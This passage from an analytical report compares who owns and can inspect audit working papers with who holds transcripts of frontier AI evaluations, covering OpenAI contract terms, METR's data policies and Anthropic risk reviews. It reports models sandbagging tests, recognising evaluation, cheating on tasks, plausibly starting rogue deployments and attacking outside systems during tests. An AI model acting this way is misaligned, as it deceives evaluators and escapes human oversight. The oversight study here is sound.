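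In August 2026, the board released its annual reports on the six largest firms. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reported that the results had improved. The improvement is weaker evidence of better audits than it looks, because inspection results also depend on which audits the inspectors choose and how strictly they judge them.

The board has been under pressure. It survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, and in December 2025 it adopted a 2026 budget of $362.1 million that shrank its workforce and roughly halved its members' pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). CFO Dive reported that the SEC, which oversees the board, approved the budget, a cut of 9.4%. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved $350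 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. That would be about an eighth less than in 2025.

The PCAOB is also changing how it inspects audits. Demetrios Logothetis, who chairs the board, wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients and risky areas of accounting. He expects this could let the board inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). In its *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, the PCAOB promises to focus inspections more on firms' quality-control systems and enforcement on significant violations. In May 2026 the board launched a council of outsiders to advise on the redesign, and it has posted the council's discussion materials (PCAOB, 2026). In September it amended its quality-control standard, partly to reduce compliance costs.

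The board can still demand working papers, and using firms' own assessments may be a sensible way to direct a smaller staff. But it makes the inspectors more dependent on what firms tell them. A firm with poor quality controls may also be poor at assessing its own risks, and a firm might deceive the inspectors, as happened in Britain.

### The false documents at KPMG

Carillion, a British construction and services company, collapsed in January 2018. A few months earlier, inspectors from the Financial Reporting Council, the UK audit regulator, had reviewed KPMG's audit of the company's 2016 accounts.

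During that review, members of the audit team gave the inspectors false or misleading documents, including meeting minutes that staff had written during the inspection but presented as though they came from the original audit. KPMG discovered the misconduct and reported it to the regulator. In 2022, a disciplinary tribunal fined the firm £14.4 million for this and for similar misconduct in the inspection of another audit, and penalised several of the people involved.

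The weak point was the inspectors' reliance on KPMG to supply an authentic file, not the firm's ownership of its papers or the inspectors' power to see them. Under a rule like the one in AS 1215, the staff could have legitimately added the minutes late, with the true date, the author's name and an explanation. Dated truthfully, the minutes would have been poor evidence and would have shown that the original file was incomplete, but the false date made them look like good evidence.

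The lock date helps only if someone can verify it. If the firm controls both the file and the system that records when each paper was added, an inspector may have trouble telling an old document from a new one. In the Carillion case, people inside the firm exposed what had happened, but a regulator can't count on that.

### The Chinese papers that US inspectors couldn't read

Inspectors can also be unable to get audit papers that are genuine and complete. US regulators anticipated this problem. When the SEC wrote its retention rule in 2003, it refused to exempt foreign firms that audited companies listed in the US, but left access to those firms' papers for later discussion. A year later, commenters warned the PCAOB that a proposal on the work of other auditors could conflict with foreign laws. The board had considered making the office that signed an audit report hold the papers of every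 auditor that contributed to it. It settled for requiring that office to hold certain summaries and have access to the rest.

Even when the signing office could see the audit papers, US inspectors might not be able to. Under Chinese law, firms needed official permission to give audit papers to foreign regulators, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In December 2021, the PCAOB formally determined that it could not completely inspect or investigate accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. US investors were buying shares in Chinese companies whose auditors had registered with the PCAOB but went largely uninspected.

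The firms risked breaking Chinese law if they obeyed an American demand. Congress put pressure on their clients instead. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares on US markets if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

In August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The agreement let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete, unredacted working papers, and interview the people who did the work. That autumn, its staff went to Hong Kong and inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December, the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

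In reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it inspected: all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. The firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. Eight audits are too few to judge Chinese auditing as a whole, and PCAOB inspectors tend to choose riskier ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

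Still, investors could not have learned of these deficiencies from the audit reports, and the auditor's ownership of the papers did not reveal them. Ownership protects the auditor more than the public unless the auditor must keep the papers and outsiders can inspect them. An AI evaluator that owned all 200 transcripts would be just as well protected from anyone who doubted its score if no body with the PCAOB's standing could ask to read them.

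## Why do internal-audit papers belong to the organisation?

Internal auditors check whether an organisation's own systems work, such as those for approving payments or protecting customers' data. They report mainly to the board and senior managers on what needs fixing, whereas external auditors report for people outside the organisation. The organisation normally owns its internal auditors' papers, including the pages that criticise its managers.

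### Whom internal auditors serve

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets the profession's rules. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, define internal auditing as an independent and objective service that gives the board and management assurance and advice. The public benefits too, but mostly because better-run organisations do less harm and earn more trust.

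Suppose a bank requires two people to approve every payment over $10,000. Its internal auditors check 60 such payments and find that nine had only one approver. Auditors call this gap between the bank's rule and what its staff did a finding. They work with managers to find the cause, then issue a report explaining how serious the problem is, who has to fix it and by when. Later they check whether those people fixed it.

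The head of internal audit, whom the IIA calls the chief audit executive, usually reports to both the board and a senior manager, preferably the chief executive. The board, often acting through its audit committee, a group of directors who oversee auditing, authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive and receives the findings. The senior manager handles everyday administration.

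An internal audit manager who reports to an executive as well as the audit committee can find it harder to be objective. *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Interagency Policy Statement*, issued by the Federal Reserve and three other US banking agencies and revised in 2003, gives the example of a chief financial officer who sets the manager's salary and budget. The manager may then go easier on the accounting and treasury departments, which that officer runs. Ideally, the agencies say, the manager would report only to the audit committee, even about pay.

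### Which text names the owner

The Institute of Internal Auditors stated the ownership rule in a January 2009 practice advisory: "Engagement records or working papers are the property of the organization." An engagement is a single audit assignment, and its records include reports, supporting documents, review notes and correspondence in any medium.

The advisory, including its sentence about property, was non-binding advice on how to apply Standard 2330.A1, which was mandatory. The standard required the chief audit executive to control access to the records and to get approval from senior management, lawyers or both, "as appropriate", before releasing them to outsiders. It did not specify who owned the records.

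The IIA later replaced its practice advisories with new guidance. Its *Implementation Guides* (2019) list the core principles, the definition of internal auditing, the code of ethics and the standards as mandatory, and the guides themselves as recommended. The guide to Standard 2330 explains how to label, organise and review working papers, but does not mention who owns them.

Standard 14.6, which covers documentation in the current rules, also does not name an owner. It requires internal auditors to record their work well enough for another competent person to repeat it and get the same results. The chief audit executive must review and approve the documentation, and the auditors must keep it for as long as the law and the organisation's policies require. The guidance below these requirements lists what the papers should contain but does not say who owns them.

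Under Standard 5.2, auditors must respect the ownership of information they acquire, such as a supplier's price list, but the standard doesn't specify who owns the notes they write about it. For the custody, retention and release of engagement records, it refers auditors to the law and their organisation's policies. Under Standard 11.3, the chief audit executive must also seek advice from lawyers or senior managers, where required, before sending a final report outside the organisation.

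Standard 14.6 therefore doesn't establish that an organisation owns its internal-audit papers. An employment contract, the organisation's own policy or a local rule is better evidence. In Illinois, for example, the State Internal Audit Advisory Board (SIAAB) advises the auditors of state agencies. SIAAB's *Access and Disclosure of Engagement Records* (2016) quotes the 2009 advisory and concludes that internal-audit records belong to the agency, though this too is guidance.

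People within an organisation can also disagree about who owns a report. IIA-Australia's *Internal Audit Report Distribution* (2025) acknowledges the uncertainty and names the audit committee as the owner, even if an individual manager commissioned the report. In law the report would normally still belong to the company, since the committee is only part of it. In practice, a manager who asked for an audit can't treat an unwelcome report as a private document.

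### The case for organisational ownership

In-house auditors are employees who work on the organisation's time and under a mandate from its board. The Massachusetts court let the Dillons keep their work sheets because they were independent contractors rather than the company's servants. By the same reasoning, an employee's work sheets would belong to the employer. The English court similarly found in the Chantrey Martin case that the clerk's draft tax computation belonged to the accounting firm he worked for.

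Internal auditors also see far more than most employees. Their mandate gives them unrestricted access to the records, staff and premises they need, so their papers may describe security weaknesses, suspected fraud and individual salaries. A board would be reluctant to grant such access if auditors could take the notes when they left and decide what to do with them.

The organisation also needs the papers so that it can act on what the auditors find. The bank can't correct the nine payments without knowing which ones they were. It needs to know whether they all came from one branch, which might point to a careless manager, or from every branch, which might point to a fault in the payment software. The 2009 advisory recognises that managers may need working papers to substantiate or explain a finding.

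Even so, managers who want to see the papers have to ask the chief audit executive, who approves or refuses the request. This matters most during an audit, when a branch manager who saw the papers could still add the missing signatures.

The organisation also needs the papers after the people who wrote them have left. The auditor who found the nine payments may be gone by the time someone has to check the repair. Some files carry information from one audit to the next, and without them, a new chief audit executive would have to rediscover how the bank's systems work and where they failed before. At least once every five years, a qualified independent assessor has to review the internal audit function itself, and the assessor can't judge past audits without evidence of how the auditors did them. The UK government's *Internal Audit Records Management* adds that poor record-keeping by internal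 auditors can expose the wider organisation to breaches of regulations.

These are good reasons for the organisation to have the papers, but only the first, the employment argument, clearly supports ownership. A bank could fix its payments and brief a new auditor just as well with a complete copy and a firm right to use it. The employment argument has less force when the auditor is not an employee.

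### What management can keep inside

Suppose the person who approved the nine payments alone was the bank's chief executive, and a journalist or a large customer asks to see the audit. Under the former Standard 2330.A1, the chief audit executive would have needed approval from senior management or lawyers before releasing anything. The chief executive leads senior management and could probably instruct the lawyers. The current standards leave more to the organisation's policies, which senior managers help to write.

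SIAAB's guidance shows how far an organisation can restrict access to its papers. When an agency has no legal duty to disclose them, SIAAB suggests releasing a summary instead of the report or records, and telling recipients that they may not freely pass it on. The state's freedom of information law also exempts material about internal audits of public bodies, so citizens ordinarily can't use that law to get the papers.

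Organisations have respectable reasons to restrict access to internal-audit files. A file can contain an unproven suspicion about a named employee, or an exact description of how to get past a security system. SIAAB also worries that readers unfamiliar with the agency will misunderstand files that mix facts with opinions. But the same restrictions also protect a chief executive who has done something wrong.

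The organisation is also largely free to decide what it keeps. Standard 14.6 sets no lock date and no fixed retention period, whereas the papers from US public-company audits must be kept for seven years. The 2009 guidance allowed supervisors to discard their review notes once the auditors had answered the questions in them and corrected the papers. According to the 2019 guides, removing such notes from the final file was the usual practice. The finished file may therefore support its conclusion without showing that a supervisor once doubted it.

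The profession's main safeguard is the board. The chief audit executive must report results to the board as well as to senior management, and must give it the facts of any disagreement with senior managers that may affect the auditors' work. A chief audit executive who thinks managers have accepted too high a risk for the organisation, and who can't resolve the matter with senior management, must take it to the board. The 2009 guidance also recommended sending the board a separate report when sensitive findings involved senior managers.

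At the bank, the chief audit executive could therefore report the nine payments to the audit committee without the chief executive present. The IIA recommends meeting privately with the board at least once a year, and considers quarterly meetings better practice. The committee could order the chief executive to stop approving payments alone, or ask the full board to take stronger action. When the US agencies revised their statement in 2003, insured banks with at least $500 million in assets had to have an audit committee made up entirely of directors from outside management.

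This safeguard needs a board that is separate from management, and not every organisation has one. The IIA's definition of "board" covers boards of directors, audit committees and elected officials, but if an organisation has none of these, "board" can mean its head and senior management. Illinois law requires an agency's chief executive to appoint the chief internal auditor, who reports to the chief executive and communicates directly with the governing board "if applicable". In an agency without a governing board, the chief executive can appoint the auditor, receive the findings and decide whether outsiders see them.

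An independent audit committee doesn't fully solve this problem. Its directors oversee the bank on the bank's behalf, and they may decide not to tell customers about a problem the bank is already fixing because they think customers would panic. That may be sensible, but customers can't check whether it is.

Outsiders who need the papers usually have to rely on the law, which can give them access without changing who owns the papers. In Illinois, the Auditor General can demand any agency record within the scope of an audit, go to court if the agency refuses, and report the refusal to legislative leaders. Inspectors general can request information for their investigations. An internal auditor may also have a legal or professional duty to report wrongdoing outside the agency, and state law forbids the agency from retaliating against employees for certain disclosures.

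### When an outside firm does the internal audit

Many organisations hire an outside firm to do some or all of their internal auditing. By 2003 this was common enough among American banks that regulators worried directors would treat the contract as a way of handing over their responsibilities. That year, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, replaced a 1997 statement with the *Interagency Policy Statement on Internal Audit and Internal Audit Outsourcing*. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve added to the 2003 statement in *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement*.

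A bank may hire an outside firm only for a specialised task, such as auditing its computer systems, or for nearly all of its internal audit tests. Either way, the bank's directors and senior managers remain responsible for internal audit. Even when the firm does nearly all the tests, the bank's own internal audit manager approves the scope, plan and procedures, and is responsible for the findings and conclusions.

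The agencies expect a written contract. Their statement lists what such contracts "typically include", which is weaker than a legal requirement, although the agencies regard the terms as usual and customary business practice. Several of them concern the record:

- The internal audit reports are the bank's property.
- The bank gets copies of any related working papers it considers necessary, and staff it authorises get reasonable and timely access to the papers the firm prepared.
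- The contract specifies where the reports and papers are and how long the firm must keep the papers, with seven years as an example.
- Government bank examiners get full and timely access to both the reports and the papers.

Suppose a firm tests 80 of a bank's loan files and reports that 14 contain no proof of the borrower's income. The bank owns the report. The firm keeps its test sheets, but the bank can demand copies to trace the 14 loans. An examiner can also read the sheets without first showing that anything is wrong. If access is slow, the examiner may have to widen the examination, and the bank may face further supervisory action.

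The bank can also change firms without losing the history of its audits, provided it has taken copies or the old firm still has readable files. A firm may store its papers in a format that only its own software can open. The agencies noted that contracts often require the firm to maintain that software for a specified time so that the bank and the examiners can read the papers.

The agencies' list of typical terms names an owner for the reports but not for the working papers. The IIA's 2009 advisory would give the papers to the bank. If the outside firm is an accounting firm, its profession's usual rule would give them to the firm unless the contract provides otherwise. If the contract names no owner, the bank and the firm could therefore disagree about who owns the papers, but the disagreement would not matter much if the contract already settles copies, access and retention.

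The contract matters more when someone wants to hide a finding. Under the 2003 statement, the firm should promptly report every control weakness to the bank's internal audit manager. The manager should need the firm's agreement to withhold a weakness from the directors and senior management. This gives the firm some protection against a manager who wants to hide the 14 loans, though a firm that hopes to keep the contract may agree too easily.

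Accounting firms do both kinds of audit, but usually not for the same client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits a public company's external auditor from also doing its outsourced internal audit, because the firm could be checking its own work. The agencies made an exception for some small banks that have no publicly traded shares and run fairly simple operations. Such a bank can use one firm for both jobs if its audit committee approves the arrangement in advance and documents that it has considered the firm's independence.

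That firm may then hold two sets of papers about the same bank. It owns the external-audit papers, and the bank generally can't demand them. The bank owns the internal-audit report and, under the usual contract, can have copies of any supporting papers it wants. The firm is an outsider in both jobs, but it plans the external audit itself and signs its own opinion for others to rely on. In the internal audit, it follows a plan the bank has approved and helps the bank's managers do their work. So being outside the developer doesn't by itself determine whether an AI evaluator owns the transcripts.

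## Who holds the record of a frontier AI evaluation today?

The evaluator and the developer usually each have part of the record, and which part depends largely on how the evaluator accesses the model. Who owns the record depends on their contract. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts. Those terms give OpenAI much more control over the record than an audit client has over its auditor's working papers.

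### The copies each side ends up with

| Route of access | The evaluator's copy | The developer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing through the developer's servers | Its own logs, tasks, answer keys, scores and notes, but the model's hidden reasoning only if the developer shares it | Prompts and outputs, including the hidden reasoning |
| The same, with zero data retention | The same | No lasting copy of the prompts and outputs |
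| Work on the developer's premises | Its notes, and any files the developer lets it take away | Whatever the evaluator creates on the developer's systems |
| Review of the developer's own evidence | Copies of what the developer shared, plus its own notes and review | The original experiments and logs, including any it didn't share |

An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's servers normally runs the harness on its own computers. At each step, the harness usually sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the results of any commands the model ran, because the model doesn't otherwise remember it. So by the end of a run, the developer has received the task and nearly everything the model did, but not the answer key, the score or the evaluator's notes.

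In the 200-run example, the developer would have received all 40 private tasks, five times each. It could look up the 30 disputed runs and see that the model wrote an empty file. This helps in a dispute, because neither side can alter a transcript without the risk that the other will notice. But the developer could also work out the answers to the 40 tasks and train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has focused on developers' security and often overlooked evaluators' security, which makes it harder to trust an evaluator's independence or results.

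The developer's copy can also contain evidence that the evaluator lacks, such as the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI models, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control samples. Without the reasoning, Apollo would have had only the scores, which looked reassuring.

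Under zero data retention, the developer's servers process every prompt, but the developer doesn't keep the prompts or outputs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has provided this to outside testers "where needed", but doesn't explain when that is. The arrangement protects the evaluator's tasks as long as the developer deletes the data, which the evaluator can't easily check.

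It also leaves the evaluator with the only copy of the transcripts. If the evaluator loses them, nobody can reconstruct the runs, and if it changes them, nobody has another copy to compare them with. KPMG's staff could pass off new minutes as old ones partly because the firm controlled the file. If an AI agent attacks an outside system during a test, as happened in 2026, the developer has no log of its own to search.

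An evaluator that works on the developer's premises may see more than any other kind, because it can use internal systems and read internal documents. But it may leave with fewer files, because what it writes on the developer's computers stays there unless the developer lets it take copies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic began giving a METR team such access the next month.

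OpenAI signed agreements in November with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the programme fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. More access wouldn't necessarily mean a better record, because an embedded evaluator that fell out with the developer could lose its access and its files on the same day, unless it had a right to copies like the one banks usually negotiate with the firms that do their internal audits.

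An evaluator can also review the developer's evidence without running any tests. OpenAI calls this a methodology review, one of its three forms of external assessment. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, could become if someone retrained them for harm. Few organisations outside the major labs could run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and showed outside assessors its methods and test logs. The assessors recommended changes over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI kept the original records, and the assessors couldn't have detected a run that OpenAI didn't show them.

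The other two forms leave different records. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods and produces a full set of transcripts and scores. In "subject-matter expert probing", specialists try out a model and fill in surveys about it. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a version of the model that answers even harmful requests, then scored how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI used their answers in its own assessment, so much of that record consists of opinions the experts gave OpenAI.

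### The terms OpenAI has published

OpenAI published the contract excerpts in an appendix to its 2025 post and described them as "illustrative". They come from agreements on pre-release testing, and a particular evaluator's terms may differ. Some excerpts call the outside party the "Supplier" and another calls it the "Researcher" or "Receiving Party", so OpenAI probably uses more than one form of contract.

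Under the clause closest to addressing ownership, the evaluator "retains" the right to use its "work product" for research, publication and education, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, "as applicable". OpenAI can license the work back only if it has acquired rights in it, so under at least some agreements the evaluator probably transfers its work product to OpenAI. The word "retains" would suit agreements in which the evaluator keeps title. OpenAI left out the beginning of the clause, and none of the published wording names the owner.

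OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. Under the reasoning in the Ipswich Mills case, a paid assessor would still own its notes unless the contract transferred them. A contract with a "licence back" probably does transfer them.

An evaluator with only the licence could study its transcripts and write an academic paper about them, but it couldn't use them commercially, for instance to advise an insurer on the model's risks. The excerpts don't define "work product". If the term covers new tasks that an evaluator writes for the engagement, OpenAI might own part of the test set.

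Even an evaluator that owns its work can't publish it freely. The evaluator must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval, and must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission. That information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and any work product that the evaluator "created or discovered" by using them. If the model in the 200-run example were OpenAI's, the transcripts, the 45% headline score and the corrected 30% would all be OpenAI's confidential information.

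A model counts as unreleased if it is still unreleased on the proposed publication date, so this restriction should lapse once OpenAI releases the model. But the definition also covers versions and snapshots, and evaluators often test an early snapshot or one without safeguards. Suppose the evaluator ran its 200 tests on a snapshot from March and OpenAI released a slightly different model in May. The transcripts could stay confidential indefinitely because OpenAI never released the March snapshot.

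Another excerpt goes further and makes all of the evaluator's work product confidential, along with the terms of the agreement. The evaluator may not use confidential information for anything "other than to perform Services for OpenAI". Taken alone, that would forbid an evaluator from re-examining its old transcripts to answer a new question, which is how the UK AI Security Institute discovered that one model had refused much of a test. The research clause loosens this restriction if both clauses appear in the same contract.

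OpenAI's confidentiality terms have exceptions. An evaluator doesn't have to keep information secret if it can prove it had the information before OpenAI disclosed it, so tasks and answer keys written earlier should be exempt. In the excerpt addressed to researchers, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Researchers may also publish results from generally available versions of OpenAI's technology.

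That excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the evaluator must try to limit them and must let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A regulator could therefore get the 200 transcripts from the evaluator if it had the power to demand them, but might not if it only asked.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking for confidential material is easy to justify, since a report might reveal how OpenAI trains its models. Checking for accuracy is harder to separate from the evaluator's judgement. If OpenAI thinks the model cheated in 30 runs and the evaluator thinks those runs were legitimate, each may regard the other's score as a factual error, but only OpenAI has a veto. The review didn't change METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but a reader can't tell from a published report what an evaluator decided not to submit.

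The published wording sets no period for keeping transcripts and doesn't require the evaluator to return or delete them. An evaluator could comply with every excerpt and discard the record the day after its report appeared. The full contracts may cover this.

### Who decides what to publish

Publication became the main point of conflict in late 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Kalkar and colleagues think the dispute threatens the independence of the new embedded evaluations.

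Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. An external audit works in much the same way, since investors read the auditor's opinion but not the auditor's working papers. But investors can also rely on an inspector that reads those papers. A promise to publish results also doesn't settle who decides which details are too sensitive to include.

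METR has already reported on several developers at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. An evaluator with access to confidential material can therefore still publish findings that developers would not welcome.

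An older American arrangement gave developers more control over the results. Under an agreement with the US government institute that later became CAISI, developers could have the company Scale AI test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute, so they could withhold bad ones. The arrangement was meant to encourage voluntary testing and save the government the cost of building its own facilities.

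### What voluntary standards add

Evaluators have tried to limit the developer's influence through a common standard. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the network's public launch, Transluce promised a new standard for their work. That standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, and version 1 dates from December 2025.

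SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by choosing its own methods and controlling the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but they have no authority to redact a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

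The right of written approval in the OpenAI excerpts lets a developer block a whole report without giving a reason, whereas SecureBio's rule lets it object only to particular details. SecureBio has published reports on OpenAI models under this policy, so the two approaches can coexist when the developer cooperates. SecureBio's principles don't cover who owns the transcripts or how long it keeps them.

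Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps. Bak-Coleman says the employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to put pressure on an evaluator. Even an evaluator that owns every transcript and has full freedom to publish could tone down its findings because it wants to test the next model.

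The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes its members' practices for outside assessments. It lists three purposes for these assessments: confirming the developer's safety claims, adding independent methods and supplying missing expertise. An assessor confirming a claim may work mainly from the developer's files, while one that brings its own methods will create its own record.

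OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is more detailed about what a report should contain. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe the tested version, the harness, the budget and the checks for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks. It also wants them to review samples for such problems every time they run a test, and to report which successes they disqualified and why. It gives the example of METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which human review of apparent successes cut the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

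The playbook doesn't cover who owns the transcripts that these checks require, or how long anyone should keep them. It also says that those testing the capabilities of OpenAI's models should run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This is reasonable because a poor harness can make a capable model look weak, but the evaluator would then partly depend on the developer's software for its evidence.

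Governments have also published guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. Its *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators and others who run repeatable tests that are graded automatically, often by another language model. In a related series of articles, summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argued for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, except for details such as cyberattack datasets, which could help attackers or spoil later tests.

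Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full record, including confidential material, to both the company under assessment and a new body that would oversee evaluators. Others would get only the parts they need, and the public would get a formal statement of the result and its limits. The overseer would have something like the PCAOB's access to audit working papers. The company would get far more than an audit client can demand, which could cause problems if the record includes the answer keys.

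### When the developer owns the test

A dispute over FrontierMath in January 2025 showed why evaluators guard their answer keys. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with dozens of mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until after the announcement that OpenAI had funded the work.

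It soon emerged that OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with its contributors.

Outsiders couldn't confirm that the score was fair, because OpenAI had both the questions and the answers, and Epoch AI could offer little assurance beyond its trust in the agreement. Epoch AI responded by preparing a smaller set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, and a company can reasonably pay for a hard test and use it to measure its own progress.

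SecureBio has a similar safeguard. It shares some tasks with no outside organisation and regularly compares a model's results on them with its results on the shared tasks. A much higher score on the shared tasks would suggest that they had leaked into the model's training. SecureBio also withholds solutions from developers and reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't train their models to pass particular tasks. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal to give the company the whole record, SecureBio would need an exception to keep withholding this material.

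### How METR guards its copies

An evaluator that keeps transcripts has to protect them. In February 2026, METR described a policy with six levels of confidentiality. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, and only the researchers working on that evaluation can see what the model writes. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also prevents most of METR's staff from checking the transcripts behind a colleague's conclusion. An audit file, by contrast, must make sense to an experienced auditor who had no part in the work.

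In August, METR published a simpler scheme with four categories of data, from least to most sensitive:

- *Published:* transcripts and results that METR has already made public.
- *Generic model access:* unpublished results and transcripts from public models.
- *Sensitive model access:* results and outputs from private models, and anything that includes a hidden chain of thought.
- *Highly sensitive information:* a developer's business secrets, such as its training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

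Information barriers protect the two most sensitive categories. A transcript from an unreleased model belongs in the third category, though it could presumably move to the second when the developer releases the model, unless it contains hidden reasoning. METR puts a public model with zero data retention in the second category but a model without safeguards in the third, so the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI supplied without its usual safeguards would need the third category's stricter treatment.

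METR published the scheme because of two security incidents it considered near-misses. In March 2026, attackers broke into a server that one of its researchers had set up and stole a key to public AI models. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR. The researcher had no access to sensitive data.

The May incident came closer to the evaluation record. METR had accidentally made one of its databases queryable through its public transcript viewer, and a bug could have let someone read unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only material from the second category, but it also contained some sensitive transcripts. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had been probing METR's systems at about the same time, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. It has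 since separated its public websites from its internal systems.

Incidents like these give developers a legitimate reason to restrict what evaluators keep, since every extra copy is another target. Better security would address much of that concern while letting evaluators keep their evidence. METR hired a security lead and brought in outside experts for further testing. It also showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response.

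### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an evaluator can do when the developer holds the original evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions, and planned to publish a redacted version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* includes a section on Anthropic's argument and the redactions, so readers had at least one outside account of a document they couldn't see in full.

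METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. METR worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognised that Anthropic was testing it. METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more.

Anthropic then revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version in March. METR published both reviews, explained the differences, and told readers to rely on the first because it covered the report METR had originally received. An auditor has to correct a locked file in much the same way. If METR had published only the second review, readers wouldn't have known which weaknesses Anthropic had fixed after METR noticed them.

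The process still depended on Anthropic's honesty. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4, it had to assume that the company was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A developer could leave out a damaging experiment and still give METR a file that looked complete. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR had some evidence from outside the file, because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would have been less confident without that evidence.

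In May, METR published another pair of reviews, this time of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR based its review partly on new confidential material and partly on non-public information that Anthropic had shared for a previous review. If the terms of that earlier review had forbidden METR to reuse the information, METR would have had to ask Anthropic for it again, and Anthropic could have refused.

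## What did the testing incidents of 2026 show about who holds the record?

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted on real computer systems whose owners weren't involved in the testing. Someone had to search the transcripts to find out what had happened and whom to warn. In one case, a government evaluator held the transcripts. In another, a private evaluator ran the test environment, but the developer found the incidents in its own files. The largest incident happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so OpenAI held the record and outsiders could read it only if OpenAI invited them.

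### The UK institute's 122 runs

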